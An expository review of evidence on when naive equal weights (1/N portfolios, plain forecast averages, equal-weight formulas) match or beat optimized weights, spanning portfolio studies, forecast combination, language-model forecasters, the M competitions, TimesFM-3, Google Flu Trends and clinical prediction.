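*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared the equal-weight (1/N) portfolio with 14 models on seven sets of real returns. The models included plain mean-variance optimization and versions designed to reduce estimation error, some by shrinkage. None consistently beat 1/N on out-of-sample Sharpe ratio, certainty-equivalent return (the riskless return an investor would accept instead of the portfolio) or turnover (how much trading a strategy requires).

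DeMiguel and colleagues also simulated returns with properties like those of the US stock market. The optimizers needed about 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes a popular account that describes the second figure as a wait of "about five hundred years", but warns that the research behind it is less clear-cut than the account suggests.

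Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, give a formula that shows where such figures come from. Let S be the best possible monthly Sharpe ratio and let η = N/T be the number of assets per month of data. When N and T are both large, plain mean-variance optimization achieves a fraction

√[(1 − η) / (1 + η/S²)]

of the best ratio. Take S = 0.144, which is 0.5 a year and close to the record of the S&P 500. With 25 assets and 120 months of data, the optimizer achieves 27% of the best ratio. If 1/N achieves 85%, the optimizer needs about 3,200 months to catch up, which nearly matches the simulation.

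The 3,000-month figure depends heavily on that 85%. The optimizer would need about 430 months if 1/N achieved only half of the best ratio, and more than 11,000 if 1/N achieved 95% of it. The figure describes a market in which equal weights are already nearly right, so it does not apply to every set of assets.

### An example with eleven assets

Pav examines one of DeMiguel and colleagues' data sets, which covers ten US industry portfolios and the overall market. From 1927 to 2013, equal weights had a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.65. The weights that best fitted the whole period had a ratio of 0.99, but no investor could have known them in advance.

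Suppose that 0.99 is the true maximum and that the investor has five years of data. Pav proves that, with normally distributed returns, the average Sharpe ratio of an estimated portfolio cannot exceed

√n · S² / √(p − 1 + n·S²),

where n is the number of years, p the number of assets and S now the best yearly ratio. The result covers methods that do not favour any particular portfolio in advance, so it excludes 1/N itself. Here n is 5, p is 11 and S is 0.99, which gives 2.19/3.86 = 0.57. Even a very good method therefore falls short of 0.65 on average. Pav puts the chance that plain optimization beats equal weights at about one in three.

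The bound reaches 0.65 with about eight years of data, far less than 3,000 months, because the assumed gap between equal weights and the best weights is so large. Part of that gap comes from overfitting, and Pav's correction for it lowers the 0.99 to about 0.92. The five-year bound is then 0.50, and the optimizer needs about twelve years of data to have a chance of matching equal weights.

Adding assets can lower the bound even when it makes a better portfolio possible, because that portfolio is harder to find. In another of Pav's examples, an investor has four years of daily returns on six assets. The best portfolio of these assets has a Sharpe ratio of 1.25, and the bound is 0.93. With 24 assets, the best ratio rises to 1.6 but the bound falls to 0.89.

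### Do the results hold up with newer data?

In *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison on six of the data sets with returns up to 2023. They estimated weights from the previous 120 months, rebalanced monthly and charged 0.5% for trading. Again, no strategy consistently beat 1/N. But the strategies from the original study had significantly higher Sharpe ratios than 1/N in 19 cases, compared with 5 in that study. With 72 comparisons at the 10% significance level, luck alone would produce about seven.

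The results for plain mean-variance optimization show how much depends on the assets and the amount of data. These are monthly Sharpe ratios from Gelmini and Uberti:

| Assets | Best weights in hindsight | Optimized, last 120 months | Optimized, all past data | 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| US industries | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
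| Market, size and value portfolios | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 20 stock portfolios and the market | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 20 stock portfolios and four factors | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

For the industries, the optimizer went from losing badly to winning clearly once it could use all the past data, at most about 490 months. It also won with the 20 stock portfolios, which group companies by size and by how cheap their shares are. Its lead widened when four factor portfolios were added, such as one that buys stocks that have recently done well and sells those that have done badly. Researchers chose those factors partly because of their high past returns, so the last row is not a fair test.

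Gelmini and Uberti attribute the extra wins to more volatile markets since 2004. This explanation fits a prediction in the original study, but they did not separate the effect of volatility from the effects of other changes over the period.

Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, had already argued that DeMiguel and colleagues tested portfolios with unusually high estimation risk and extreme turnover. Turnover was also extreme in Gelmini and Uberti's test on industries, where the optimized portfolio traded an average of 154 times its own value each month, compared with about 2% of its value for 1/N. Kirby and Ostdiek propose milder strategies, one of which gives more weight to assets whose returns have varied less and ignores correlations and expected returns. They report that their strategies beat 1/N even with high trading costs.

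Given this objection, the 1/N studies are good evidence against optimizing everything at once from a few years of returns, but much weaker evidence against using the data at all. Variances are easier to estimate than expected returns, and a rule that uses only variances has fewer sources of error.

### When equal weights are nearly optimal

Equal weights do well when the assets differ mainly in ways that cancel out. Yuan and Zhou prove this for a market with one common source of return, such as the overall stock market. Asset i returns

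Rᵢ = βᵢ · F + εᵢ,

where F is the common return, βᵢ is the asset's exposure to it and εᵢ is noise specific to the asset. The 1/N portfolio returns the average β times F, plus the average of the noise terms. If those terms are uncorrelated and their variances have an upper limit, the variance of their average is at most that limit divided by N. It disappears as N grows, and the Sharpe ratio of 1/N approaches that of F, which is the best available.

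As the number of assets grows, the Sharpe ratio of an equal-weight portfolio quickly approaches the best possible one. In simulations where the best Sharpe ratio is 0.50, equal weights achieve 0.41 with 5 assets, 0.475 with 25 and 0.497 with 100. These results don't depend on the amount of data available, because equal weighting requires no estimates.

Real stocks do not fit this model exactly. Yuan and Zhou grouped S&P 500 companies by size and computed the best weights in hindsight for 1957 to 2021. These weights had a Sharpe ratio of 0.97 with 10 groups and 1.63 with 100, compared with about 0.55 for equal weights. Most of the increase from 10 groups to 100 is overfitting, since Pav's correction reduces both figures to about 0.88. That is still well above 0.55, so better weights than 1/N probably existed, but they are hard to find in time to use them.

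With few assets and plenty of data, Yuan and Zhou did find better weights. They used 30 years of returns to choose weights for portfolios sorted by company size and tested them from 2003 to 2022. They also tried the minimum-variance portfolio, which ignores expected returns and only tries to reduce risk, both alone and combined with 1/N. The yearly Sharpe ratios were:

| Number of assets | 1/N | Mean-variance | Minimum-variance | Minimum-variance with 1/N |
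|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Even plain optimization beat equal weighting with up to 20 assets, but it did far worse with 50. A Sharpe ratio measured over 19 years has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. Yuan and Zhou also report that the gains required at least 30 years of data.

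Yuan and Zhou's other way to beat 1/N is to use information beyond past returns. Over the period from 1983 to 2021, combining an equal-weight portfolio of all stocks with trading signals from published research raised its Sharpe ratio from 0.73 to 1.97. They warn that the gain may not last, since such signals tend to weaken after publication. Machine-learning forecasts of returns also helped.

### Equal weights as the cautious choice

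Another argument for 1/N does not assume the assets are alike. Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal proved in 2012 that, for a broad class of risk measures, an investor who guards against the worst plausible model of returns will move toward equal weights as the range of plausible models widens. Economists call this uncertainty about which model is right "ambiguity".

A simplified version explains why. Suppose the investor has estimated expected returns m and believes that the true ones lie somewhere within a distance κ of m. For any weights w, the worst case is

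w′m − κ · √(Σwᵢ²).

The second term is a penalty for concentration. If the weights must add up to 1, then

Σwᵢ² = 1/N + Σ(wᵢ − 1/N)²,

so the penalty is smallest when every weight is 1/N. As κ grows, the penalty outweighs any differences among the estimates. Take the two assets from before, with estimated returns of 6% and 4%, and ignore their risk. If κ is 2 percentage points, the cautious investor puts everything into the first asset. At 5 points the split is 65 to 35, and at 20 points it is 54 to 46. An error of 5 points is not extreme, because ten years of data on an asset with a standard deviation of 20% leaves a standard error of 6.3 points in its average return.

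Extreme caution leads to 1/N only if the investor is equally uncertain about every asset and has to put all the money into risky assets. A cautious investor who knows one asset better than the others would lean toward it. If cash were allowed, the investor in the example would hold only cash once κ passed 7.2 points, because every risky portfolio would then have a lower worst-case return than cash.

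Yuan and Zhou point to a related result for investors who combine an estimated portfolio with 1/N. If the estimation risk is high enough, the best mixture is almost entirely 1/N. The more reliable data investors have, the further the best mixture moves from that default.

### Language models as traders

Researchers have recently begun comparing language models with index funds and equal-weight portfolios, since the models can read company news as well as process past prices. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests them as trading agents. Each day an agent receives prices, company accounts and news about a set of large US stocks, and decides what to buy, sell or keep. The test covers four months of 2025, chosen to fall after the models' training data ended. Most agents struggled to beat simply buying and holding the same stocks, although several earned higher returns or took less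 risk.

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) re-examined published language-model strategies over two decades and more than 100 stocks, using a testing framework they introduced called FINSABER. The advantages reported in earlier, narrower tests shrank considerably. The strategies were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones.

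In the two-decade test, a model trading in 2010 may have read about 2011 during its training. That should help the models, so their poor results are stronger evidence against them. A test that starts after training avoids this problem but is short, because developers soon replace the model. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so neither result measures what the best current models can do.

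Short tests also have little statistical power. Suppose an agent's expected lead over buy-and-hold is 5 percentage points a year, and that lead has a yearly standard deviation of 10 points. Over four months, the expected lead is 1.7 points and the standard deviation is 5.8 points. The agent finishes ahead about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for an agent with no skill. Its expected lead would take 16 years to reach two standard errors.

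Testing many agents and reporting only the best brings back the optimizer's curse. If ten agents have no skill and their luck is independent, the best of them will, on average, finish a four-month test almost 9 percentage points ahead of buy-and-hold. A test of a few weeks or months can still show that an agent places invalid orders, trades so often that costs use up its returns, or puts everything into one stock, because these faults appear in its daily record of trades.

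## When does a plain average of forecasts beat fitted weights?

In practice, a plain average of forecasts has often beaten fitted weights. It tends to do so when the best possible weights would improve on it only slightly and there are few past forecasts from which to estimate them. Averaging cancels some of the forecasts' errors, and for squared or absolute error, the plain average's error is never larger than the average error of the individual forecasts. Giving more weight to the better forecasters should reduce the error further, and in 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger showed how to choose those weights.

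Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the combined error has variance

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

Bates and Granger's optimal weight makes this as small as possible:

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Suppose two forecasts have error standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The optimal weight on the better forecast is 0.68, which gives a combined error variance of 0.87. Equal weights give 0.91, which is only about 4.5% higher.

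With more forecasts, this becomes the formula for the minimum-variance portfolio, with forecast errors in place of returns. As with portfolios, high correlations can produce extreme weights. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that, with two forecasts, the worse one gets a negative weight when the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, which is 0.83 in the example. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives the better forecast a weight of 129% and the other −29%.

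### The forecast combination puzzle

Bates and Granger themselves noticed that estimated weights did not always beat a plain average. In a 1989 review, Robert Clemen asked why the average was so hard to improve on, and in 2004 James Stock and Mark Watson named the problem the "forecast combination puzzle". *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2019) traces this history and reviews the proposed explanations.

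The most studied explanation is estimation error, because the analyst has to infer the variances and the correlation from past errors. Claeskens and colleagues therefore treat the weight itself as random. If the estimated weight is independent of the current forecasts y₁ and y₂, the variance of the combined forecast rises by

var(w) · var(y₁ − y₂).

If the weight is correlated with the forecasts, the combination also has a bias of cov(w, y₁ − y₂), even though each forecast is unbiased. A plain average has neither problem.

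For two forecasts, using a weight w instead of w* adds (w − w*)² · var(y₁ − y₂) to the error variance. Equal weights are therefore more accurate when the typical error in the estimated weight is larger than the distance between w* and one half. In the example that distance is 0.18, so an analyst who cannot estimate the weight to within about 0.18 would do better with the plain average.

A compromise is to ignore the correlations and weight each forecast by the inverse of its past mean squared error. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis recommended this in the 2009 paper that Claeskens and colleagues set out to explain, and Kirby and Ostdiek used the same simplification in their portfolios. This approach gives up some accuracy in theory but leaves far fewer quantities to estimate.

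### How much history fitted weights need

Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, compare the possible gain from better weights with the cost of estimating them. Let m be the number of forecasters and T the number of past cases. The weights add up to 1, so the analyst has to estimate m − 1 of them. Under conditions favourable to fitting, estimation raises the expected squared error by about (m − 1)/T of the optimal loss. The plain average therefore wins when

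(L_avg − L_opt) / L_opt < (m − 1)/T,

where L_avg is the loss from averaging and L_opt is the loss from the best weights. Both losses include shocks that nobody could have forecast. Those shocks make any improvement in the weights a smaller fraction of the total.

For ten forecasters and 40 past quarters, the penalty is 9/40, or 22.5%. With 1,000 past questions, it is 0.9%. The formula is an approximation that works best when the number of past cases, T, is much larger than the number of forecasters, m. With only 40 cases and normally distributed errors, the penalty is closer to 30%.

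In the two-forecast example, the possible gain of 4.5% offsets the penalty after about 22 cases. If ten forecasters offered the same gain, the analyst would need about 200 cases, which is 50 years of quarterly forecasts. Over that time, the forecasters' relative skill would probably change, so old errors would no longer be a good guide to the right weights.

Elliott and Liao compared the plain average with fitted weights on forecasts of US economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using data from 1968 to 2019. They tested all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had made predictions for more than 40 of the same periods. The plain average did better out of sample in about half of the groups. Many groups share members and periods, so their results are not independent. Groups of three also require only two fitted weights, and fitting would have been harder with a larger panel.

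Fitted weights can improve only slightly on a plain average because professional forecasters resemble one another. In the survey, their errors had similar variances and were positively correlated for every pair of forecasters. Equal weights are exactly optimal when each forecaster's errors have the same total covariance with those of the group, a condition that many patterns of correlation satisfy.

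Elliott and Liao also generated random patterns of correlation for equally accurate forecasters, keeping the correlations and the best weights non-negative. With seven forecasters, the estimation penalty exceeded the possible gain for nearly all patterns when there were 100 past cases, and still for about 90% when there were 200.

### Near-duplicates and bad forecasters

A plain average does poorly when many of the forecasts are near-copies, because it counts the same opinion several times. The best response is then to drop the redundant forecasts and average the rest. Elliott and Liao simulated eight equally accurate forecasters, with 100 past cases for fitting. The table gives the average squared error, of which 1.00 is unforecastable:

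| Redundant forecasters | Best possible | Plain average | Fitted weights | Fitted weights shrunk toward equal | Subset with lowest past error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.74 | 1.61 | 1.70 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.16 | 1.21 |

Fitted weights clearly beat the plain average when there are six redundant forecasters, and averaging a well-chosen subset does better still. When only one forecaster is redundant, the plain average beats both methods, because searching for the best subset is also a form of fitting. Shrinkage does well with one redundant forecaster, but with six it loses most of the improvement over the plain average.

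A plain average also offers little protection against a very bad forecaster. Suppose nine forecasters have independent errors with variance 1, so their average has an error variance of 0.11. Adding a tenth forecaster with an error variance of 100 raises it to 1.09, which is worse than any of the original nine alone. Qian and colleagues argue that this weakness is hard to see in published studies because someone has usually screened out the poor forecasts beforehand. Screening can be as difficult as choosing weights, so averaging screened forecasts is less simple than it looks.

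Qian and colleagues also distinguish two goals for combining forecasts. If the forecasters hold different information, a combination may beat them all. If one forecaster is already about as good as possible, the sensible goal is to match that forecaster. Matching the best of K forecasters adds less estimation error, because that error grows only with the logarithm of K, while the error from estimating the best combination grows roughly in proportion to K when there is plenty of data. They propose a method that includes the plain average as a candidate, so that it can fall back on the average when fitted weights do badly.

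### Pooling forecasts from language models

Language models make it easy to collect many forecasts of the same events, which should favor fitted weights. Researchers usually judge such forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

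In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about questions from Manifold Markets, a prediction site that uses play money. Douven fitted the weights on 160 questions and tested them on 94 that were resolved after all the models' training data ended. A logistic regression scored 0.241 and a small neural network 0.264, compared with 0.313 for the plain average and 0.343 for the median. Elliott and Liao's formula gives a penalty of about 9% for 15 forecasters and 160 cases, and the plain average's score was 30% above the regression's. The formula assumes weights that add up to 1, so this is only a rough check.

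The result is weaker evidence for fitted weights than it seems. Answering 50% every time would have beaten the plain average and done only slightly worse than the regression, so much of the gain may have come from making overconfident forecasts more moderate. Douven also found a formula that uses only the difference between two models' probabilities and scores 0.243, almost as good as the regression, though its answers always lie between 27% and 73%. The regression had a lower error than the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large improvements on a minority of them.

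Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, had much more data. They used ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting ability, and sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups. The models in each group had answered the same 1,006 to 2,969 subquestions. Peng and colleagues fitted weights for pairs of models on about half of these subquestions and tested the weights on the rest. With two weights and at least 500 training cases, the estimation penalty is no more than about 0.4%. Fitted weights beat the plain average in 949 of 1,121 pairs, or 85%.

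Their headline result is that in 11 of the 16 groups, two weaker models matched or beat the group's strongest model. But they counted a group as a success if any of its pairs succeeded on the test questions. With an average of 70 pairs per group, some would probably succeed by luck. By the same criterion, the plain average succeeded in 8 of the 16 groups, although only 6% of its pairs matched the strongest model.

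Across all pairs, where this selection does not apply, fitted weights matched or beat the strongest model in 28% of cases, compared with 6% for the plain average. So selection inflates the 11 out of 16 but does not explain why fitted weights beat averaging. Peng and colleagues also picked the strongest model by its score on the test questions, which makes that model look better than it is and the pairs look worse by comparison.

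Some of the advantage probably comes from rescaling, as in Douven's study. Peng and colleagues did not require the weights to add up to 1. In the five groups where they report the largest gains, the best pair's weights add up to between 0.66 and 0.79, so the fitted rule also cut the probabilities by a fifth to a third, which a plain average cannot do. When Peng and colleagues recalibrated single models instead, the best recalibrated model matched the best pair in only 2 of the 16 groups. But they used a different kind of adjustment, so this test does not show how much of the gain came from rescaling.

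The choice among fixed rules may matter less. The AIA Forecaster, a 2025 system, gathers several forecasts of the same event from AI agents that can search for information. The mean and median of those forecasts were about equally accurate.

Douven cites an earlier study in which the median of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 human forecasters, but that study had only 31 questions. Prediction markets set a higher standard than such a crowd, because traders can react to one another and to news. Four of Douven's models have training data that ends in September 2024. Market prices from that date scored 0.204, and the four models scored between 0.328 and 0.389.

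### When the best single model beats the average

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports a forecasting tournament in which a single model beat every broad average. Language models and people predicted which of 30 Kickstarter technology projects would raise the most money, while the fundraising was still under way. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and its choices produced a ranking. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the final ranking by money raised. The best of three trained investors reached 0.45, and the pooled choices of 346 managers reached 0.19.

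The best model alone had a correlation of 0.74. Combining all the models, all the people, or everyone together gave a lower correlation, and adding the best investor to the best model lowered it to 0.67. Only combining two of the strongest models, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.71, gave a higher correlation, 0.77, and that gain of 0.03 was not statistically significant.

Nobody knew which model was best until the projects had closed, which makes matching it a questionable goal, even though the models differed greatly in skill. Someone choosing a model at random could have expected a correlation of 0.51, the average across the models. Choosing the top model afterwards also selects for luck, especially with only 30 projects.

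Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects. The models' rankings in the two tests had a correlation of about 0.54, and the best models from the first test were again among the strongest. A track record would therefore have helped to choose a good model, but the evidence doesn't show that it would have identified the best one.

### The M competitions

In 1982, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran the first M competition, a public contest between simple and elaborate forecasting methods on 1,001 business and economic data series. They concluded that complex statistical methods did not necessarily forecast better than simple ones. A simple method called Theta won the third competition, published in 2000.

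Elaborate methods did better in the fourth competition, M4, in 2018. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, rescored its leading entries on 1,000 monthly series. They measured error relative to a seasonally adjusted rule that repeats the latest value, which scores 1.00. A plain average of three exponential smoothing methods, which give more weight to recent observations, scored 0.91. The overall winner, which combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, scored 0.85.

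FFORMA, which had come second overall, had the best score in this sample, 0.83. It uses fitted weights, but it learns from thousands of series how the best weights depend on features such as trend and seasonality. It therefore has far more past cases than an analyst who fits weights to a single series, which favors fitting. The winner of the fifth competition, held in 2020 with Walmart sales data, trained many machine-learning models and averaged their forecasts with equal weights.

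### TimesFM-3 against classical methods

Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, takes learning from other series much further. It is a neural network with 330 million parameters, trained on more than a trillion data points. Although its training was heavy optimization, it works like a default policy on a new series because it forecasts the series without fitting anything to it.

Public test data may already be in a model's training set, so Ebrahim and El-Kotory generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes. Each series had 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations, and each method forecast the next 12. They compared TimesFM-3 with Theta and automatic versions of two standard methods, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, which predicts from recent values and recent errors. They also tested a plain average of those three methods' forecasts and a "seasonal naive" rule, which repeats the value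 from one season earlier, or the latest value if the series has no seasons.

The table shows each method's error as a multiple of the lowest error in the same scenario, where a scenario is one process at one length:

| Method | Median scenario | Worst scenario | Worst, excluding series with two seasonal cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Plain average of three methods | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
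| Exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

TimesFM-3 was rarely far from the best method, while each classical method failed badly in at least one case. The plain average did worse than ARIMA, one of the methods it averaged, because it also included Theta, which fails when seasonal patterns change over time. The figure of 2.72 for exponential smoothing overstates its failure, because part of it comes from a software fault. Another implementation would have lowered it to 2.13.

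ARIMA and exponential smoothing failed worst on series with only two seasonal cycles. Exponential smoothing had 2.7 times the error of the seasonal naive rule on 24-observation series that an exponential smoothing process had generated. With so little data, the automatic procedure never chose a seasonal model, even though the correct model was seasonal. The naive rule used the known season length and had no parameters to estimate. TimesFM-3 did about as well as the naive rule.

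Several of the results favor the classical methods:

- On seasonal series from an ARIMA process with at least four cycles, ARIMA's error was 21–24% lower than that of TimesFM-3.
- When the classical methods had to test for seasonality and the series had randomly drawn parameters, the worst cases were nearly equal, at 1.58 for ARIMA and 1.55 for TimesFM-3. ARIMA was no more accurate, but the naive rule no longer knew the season length and so set a weaker standard.
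- At 25 to 48 steps ahead, leaving out a process that levels off, ARIMA had a worst case of 1.41 and TimesFM-3 one of 1.80. On long series that had already levelled off near 200, TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128.

TimesFM-3's advantage does not extend to pretrained networks in general. Four others had worst cases between 2.18 and 3.06, at best slightly better than ARIMA's. TimesFM-3 was trained partly on artificial series, so its training data may have included some of the nine types of process.

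The scoring rule also affected the comparison. When about 70% of the values in a series are zero, as in sales of spare parts, TimesFM-3 had a lower average absolute error than the standard methods, but always forecasting zero had an even lower one. A shop that followed either set of forecasts would keep running out of stock, so a low error here is weak evidence that a forecast would help the shop manage its stock well.

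On real data, TimesFM-3's advantage mostly disappeared. It scored 0.86 on the M4 series, level with the entries ranked fifth to seventh in 2018. A plain average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA scored 0.87. Ebrahim and El-Kotory also forecast 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the model's documented training data ends. ARIMA had an average scaled error of 0.54, the plain average 0.56 and TimesFM-3 0.61, but the differences were not statistically significant. TimesFM-3 is therefore most attractive for short forecasts from short histories, where classical methods have too little data to estimate their models.

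### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of an elaborate forecast that was less accurate than the latest observed value. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate current flu levels in the United States from web searches, because official figures take a week or two to arrive. Its developers tested 50 million search terms to find those that best matched 1,152 official data points. With so many candidates, some terms matched only because they, like flu, peaked in winter, such as searches about high school basketball.

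Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, and Google revised it. David Lazer and colleagues, in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), found that the revised version overestimated flu prevalence in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They suggest that changes to Google's search service altered what people searched for, so overfitting may not be the only cause of the errors.

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos et al., 2022) compares Google's flu estimates with a rule that repeats the most recent official figure. From 2007 to 2015, the rule's average error was about half of Google's. The rule has no weights to fit, and each new figure corrects it, whereas Google's model kept the same search terms until engineers revised it.

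The search data were still useful when combined with the official figures. In Lazer and colleagues' tests, Google's estimates had an average error of 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a model based on past official figures and 0.23 for a model that used both.

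## Do simple formulas match complex models in medicine, social science and biology?

Simple formulas often predict as well as complex models when the data are a modest table of well-chosen measurements, which is common in medicine and social science. An older and more famous finding is that formulas predict at least as well as experts. People tend to cite the two findings together, but many of the formulas that beat experts had weights fitted to data. Those formulas were more optimized than the experts' judgments, so their success is not evidence against optimization.

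### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl made this question prominent in 1954 with the book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Decades later, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that formulas were almost always at least as accurate as human judgment. The average advantage is modest, about 10% according to *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000). Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies that paper covered, and experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The gap can be larger in hiring, where a meta-analysis co-written by the psychologist Deniz Ones found that combining the data by formula improved predictions of job performance by more than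 50%.

Dawes argued that experts are good at choosing what to measure and bad at combining the measurements. In one study he described, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features of each biopsy and rated the overall severity. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

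Researchers also built formulas that copied experts, by fitting weights to an expert's past judgments instead of to the outcomes. These copies usually predicted outcomes better than the experts did. One explanation was that a copy applies the expert's policy without the day-to-day inconsistency. To test this, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan chose the weights at random but kept the direction of each measure, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour. The random weights predicted about as well as the copies, so the experts' useful knowledge seems to have been which measures to use and whether each counts for or against.

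### Equal weights against fitted weights

The table shows correlations with the actual outcome in three of the data sets that Dawes summarized. The results for grades are ranges because two groups of judges predicted the grades.

| Prediction | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty ratings, 111 students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
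| First-year grades, 90 students | .33–.37 | .43–.50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |

Only the last two columns bear on optimization. Equal weights predicted better than fitted weights on the two small data sets and worse on the large one. This fits Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per predictor, since the grades data had ten measures and at most nine students per measure, while the psychiatric data had 78 patients per score. But a lead of .03 among 90 students could easily be luck, so the faculty ratings are the main evidence that equal weights can predict better than fitted ones.

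The admissions committee's .19 is much weaker evidence. The committee changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students. With 23 students, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.24 to .56, which includes the .48 for equal weights. The committee had also used its ratings to choose these students, so the correlation would probably have been higher across all applicants.

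In another example from Dawes, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and they were right 74% of the time on average. Fitted formulas were right about 78% of the time, and the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time. But that last difference is only about one firm, and Dawes apparently chose the ratio after seeing the results.

### Why equal weights lose so little

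Equal weighting means converting each measure to a common scale and adding them up. Otherwise a test scored in hundreds of points would swamp a grade average between 0 and 4. If there are M measures, measure i has correlation cᵢ with the outcome, and the measures have an average correlation of r with one another, then the sum has a correlation with the outcome of

Σcᵢ / √(M + M(M − 1)r).

If three measures correlate .4, .3 and .2 with an outcome and .3 with one another, their equally weighted sum correlates .9/√4.8, or .41, with the outcome. The best possible weights count the first measure more than seven times as heavily as the third, yet they raise the correlation only to .44. Fitting has to find most of that gain in limited data, and estimation error reduces its accuracy, just as it does for fitted weights on forecasts.

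The gain is small because weighted sums of the same measures tend to be similar even when their weights differ. If X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of .80. If X and Y have a correlation of .5, the correlation between the two sums rises to .93.

Equal weights do badly when most of the measures are useless or point the wrong way. Suppose one measure has a correlation of .5 with the outcome, and nine others are unrelated to the outcome, to the first measure and to one another. The equally weighted sum of all ten has a correlation of only .16 with the outcome. Someone has to leave out the nine useless measures beforehand, so an equal-weight formula relies on a good deal of expert knowledge even though its weights aren't fitted to data.

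Equal weights can also be used when there is no outcome to fit. In the 1970s, Denver's officials could not agree on how to weigh a police bullet's stopping power against the injuries it caused and the danger to bystanders. Two researchers had ballistics experts rate the bullets on all three and weighted the ratings equally. The city adopted the bullet this method selected, which had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were plainly inferior to another bullet, and that any sensible weighting would have chosen one of those eight.

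### Machine learning against logistic regression

Medical researchers now more often compare machine-learning methods, such as random forests and neural networks, with logistic regression, which is a fitted model rather than a default.

Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected 71 such studies with 282 comparisons. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Because AUC cannot exceed 1, they analysed ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)).

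On that scale, machine learning led by 0.34 in the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, which would raise an AUC of .75 to .81. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference was 0.00 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.18). Starting from an AUC of .75, that interval is consistent with a true gap of about three points in either direction.

A comparison counted as low-risk only if its test procedure was sound and it treated both methods alike in four other respects, such as giving them the same predictors. In 68% of the studies, the test procedure was unclear or possibly biased, often because researchers had tuned a model or selected variables using all the data, including the test cases. This mistake probably favours machine learning, which has more settings to tune. The two groups of studies may also differ in other ways, so bias is a likely but unproven explanation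 for the 0.34.

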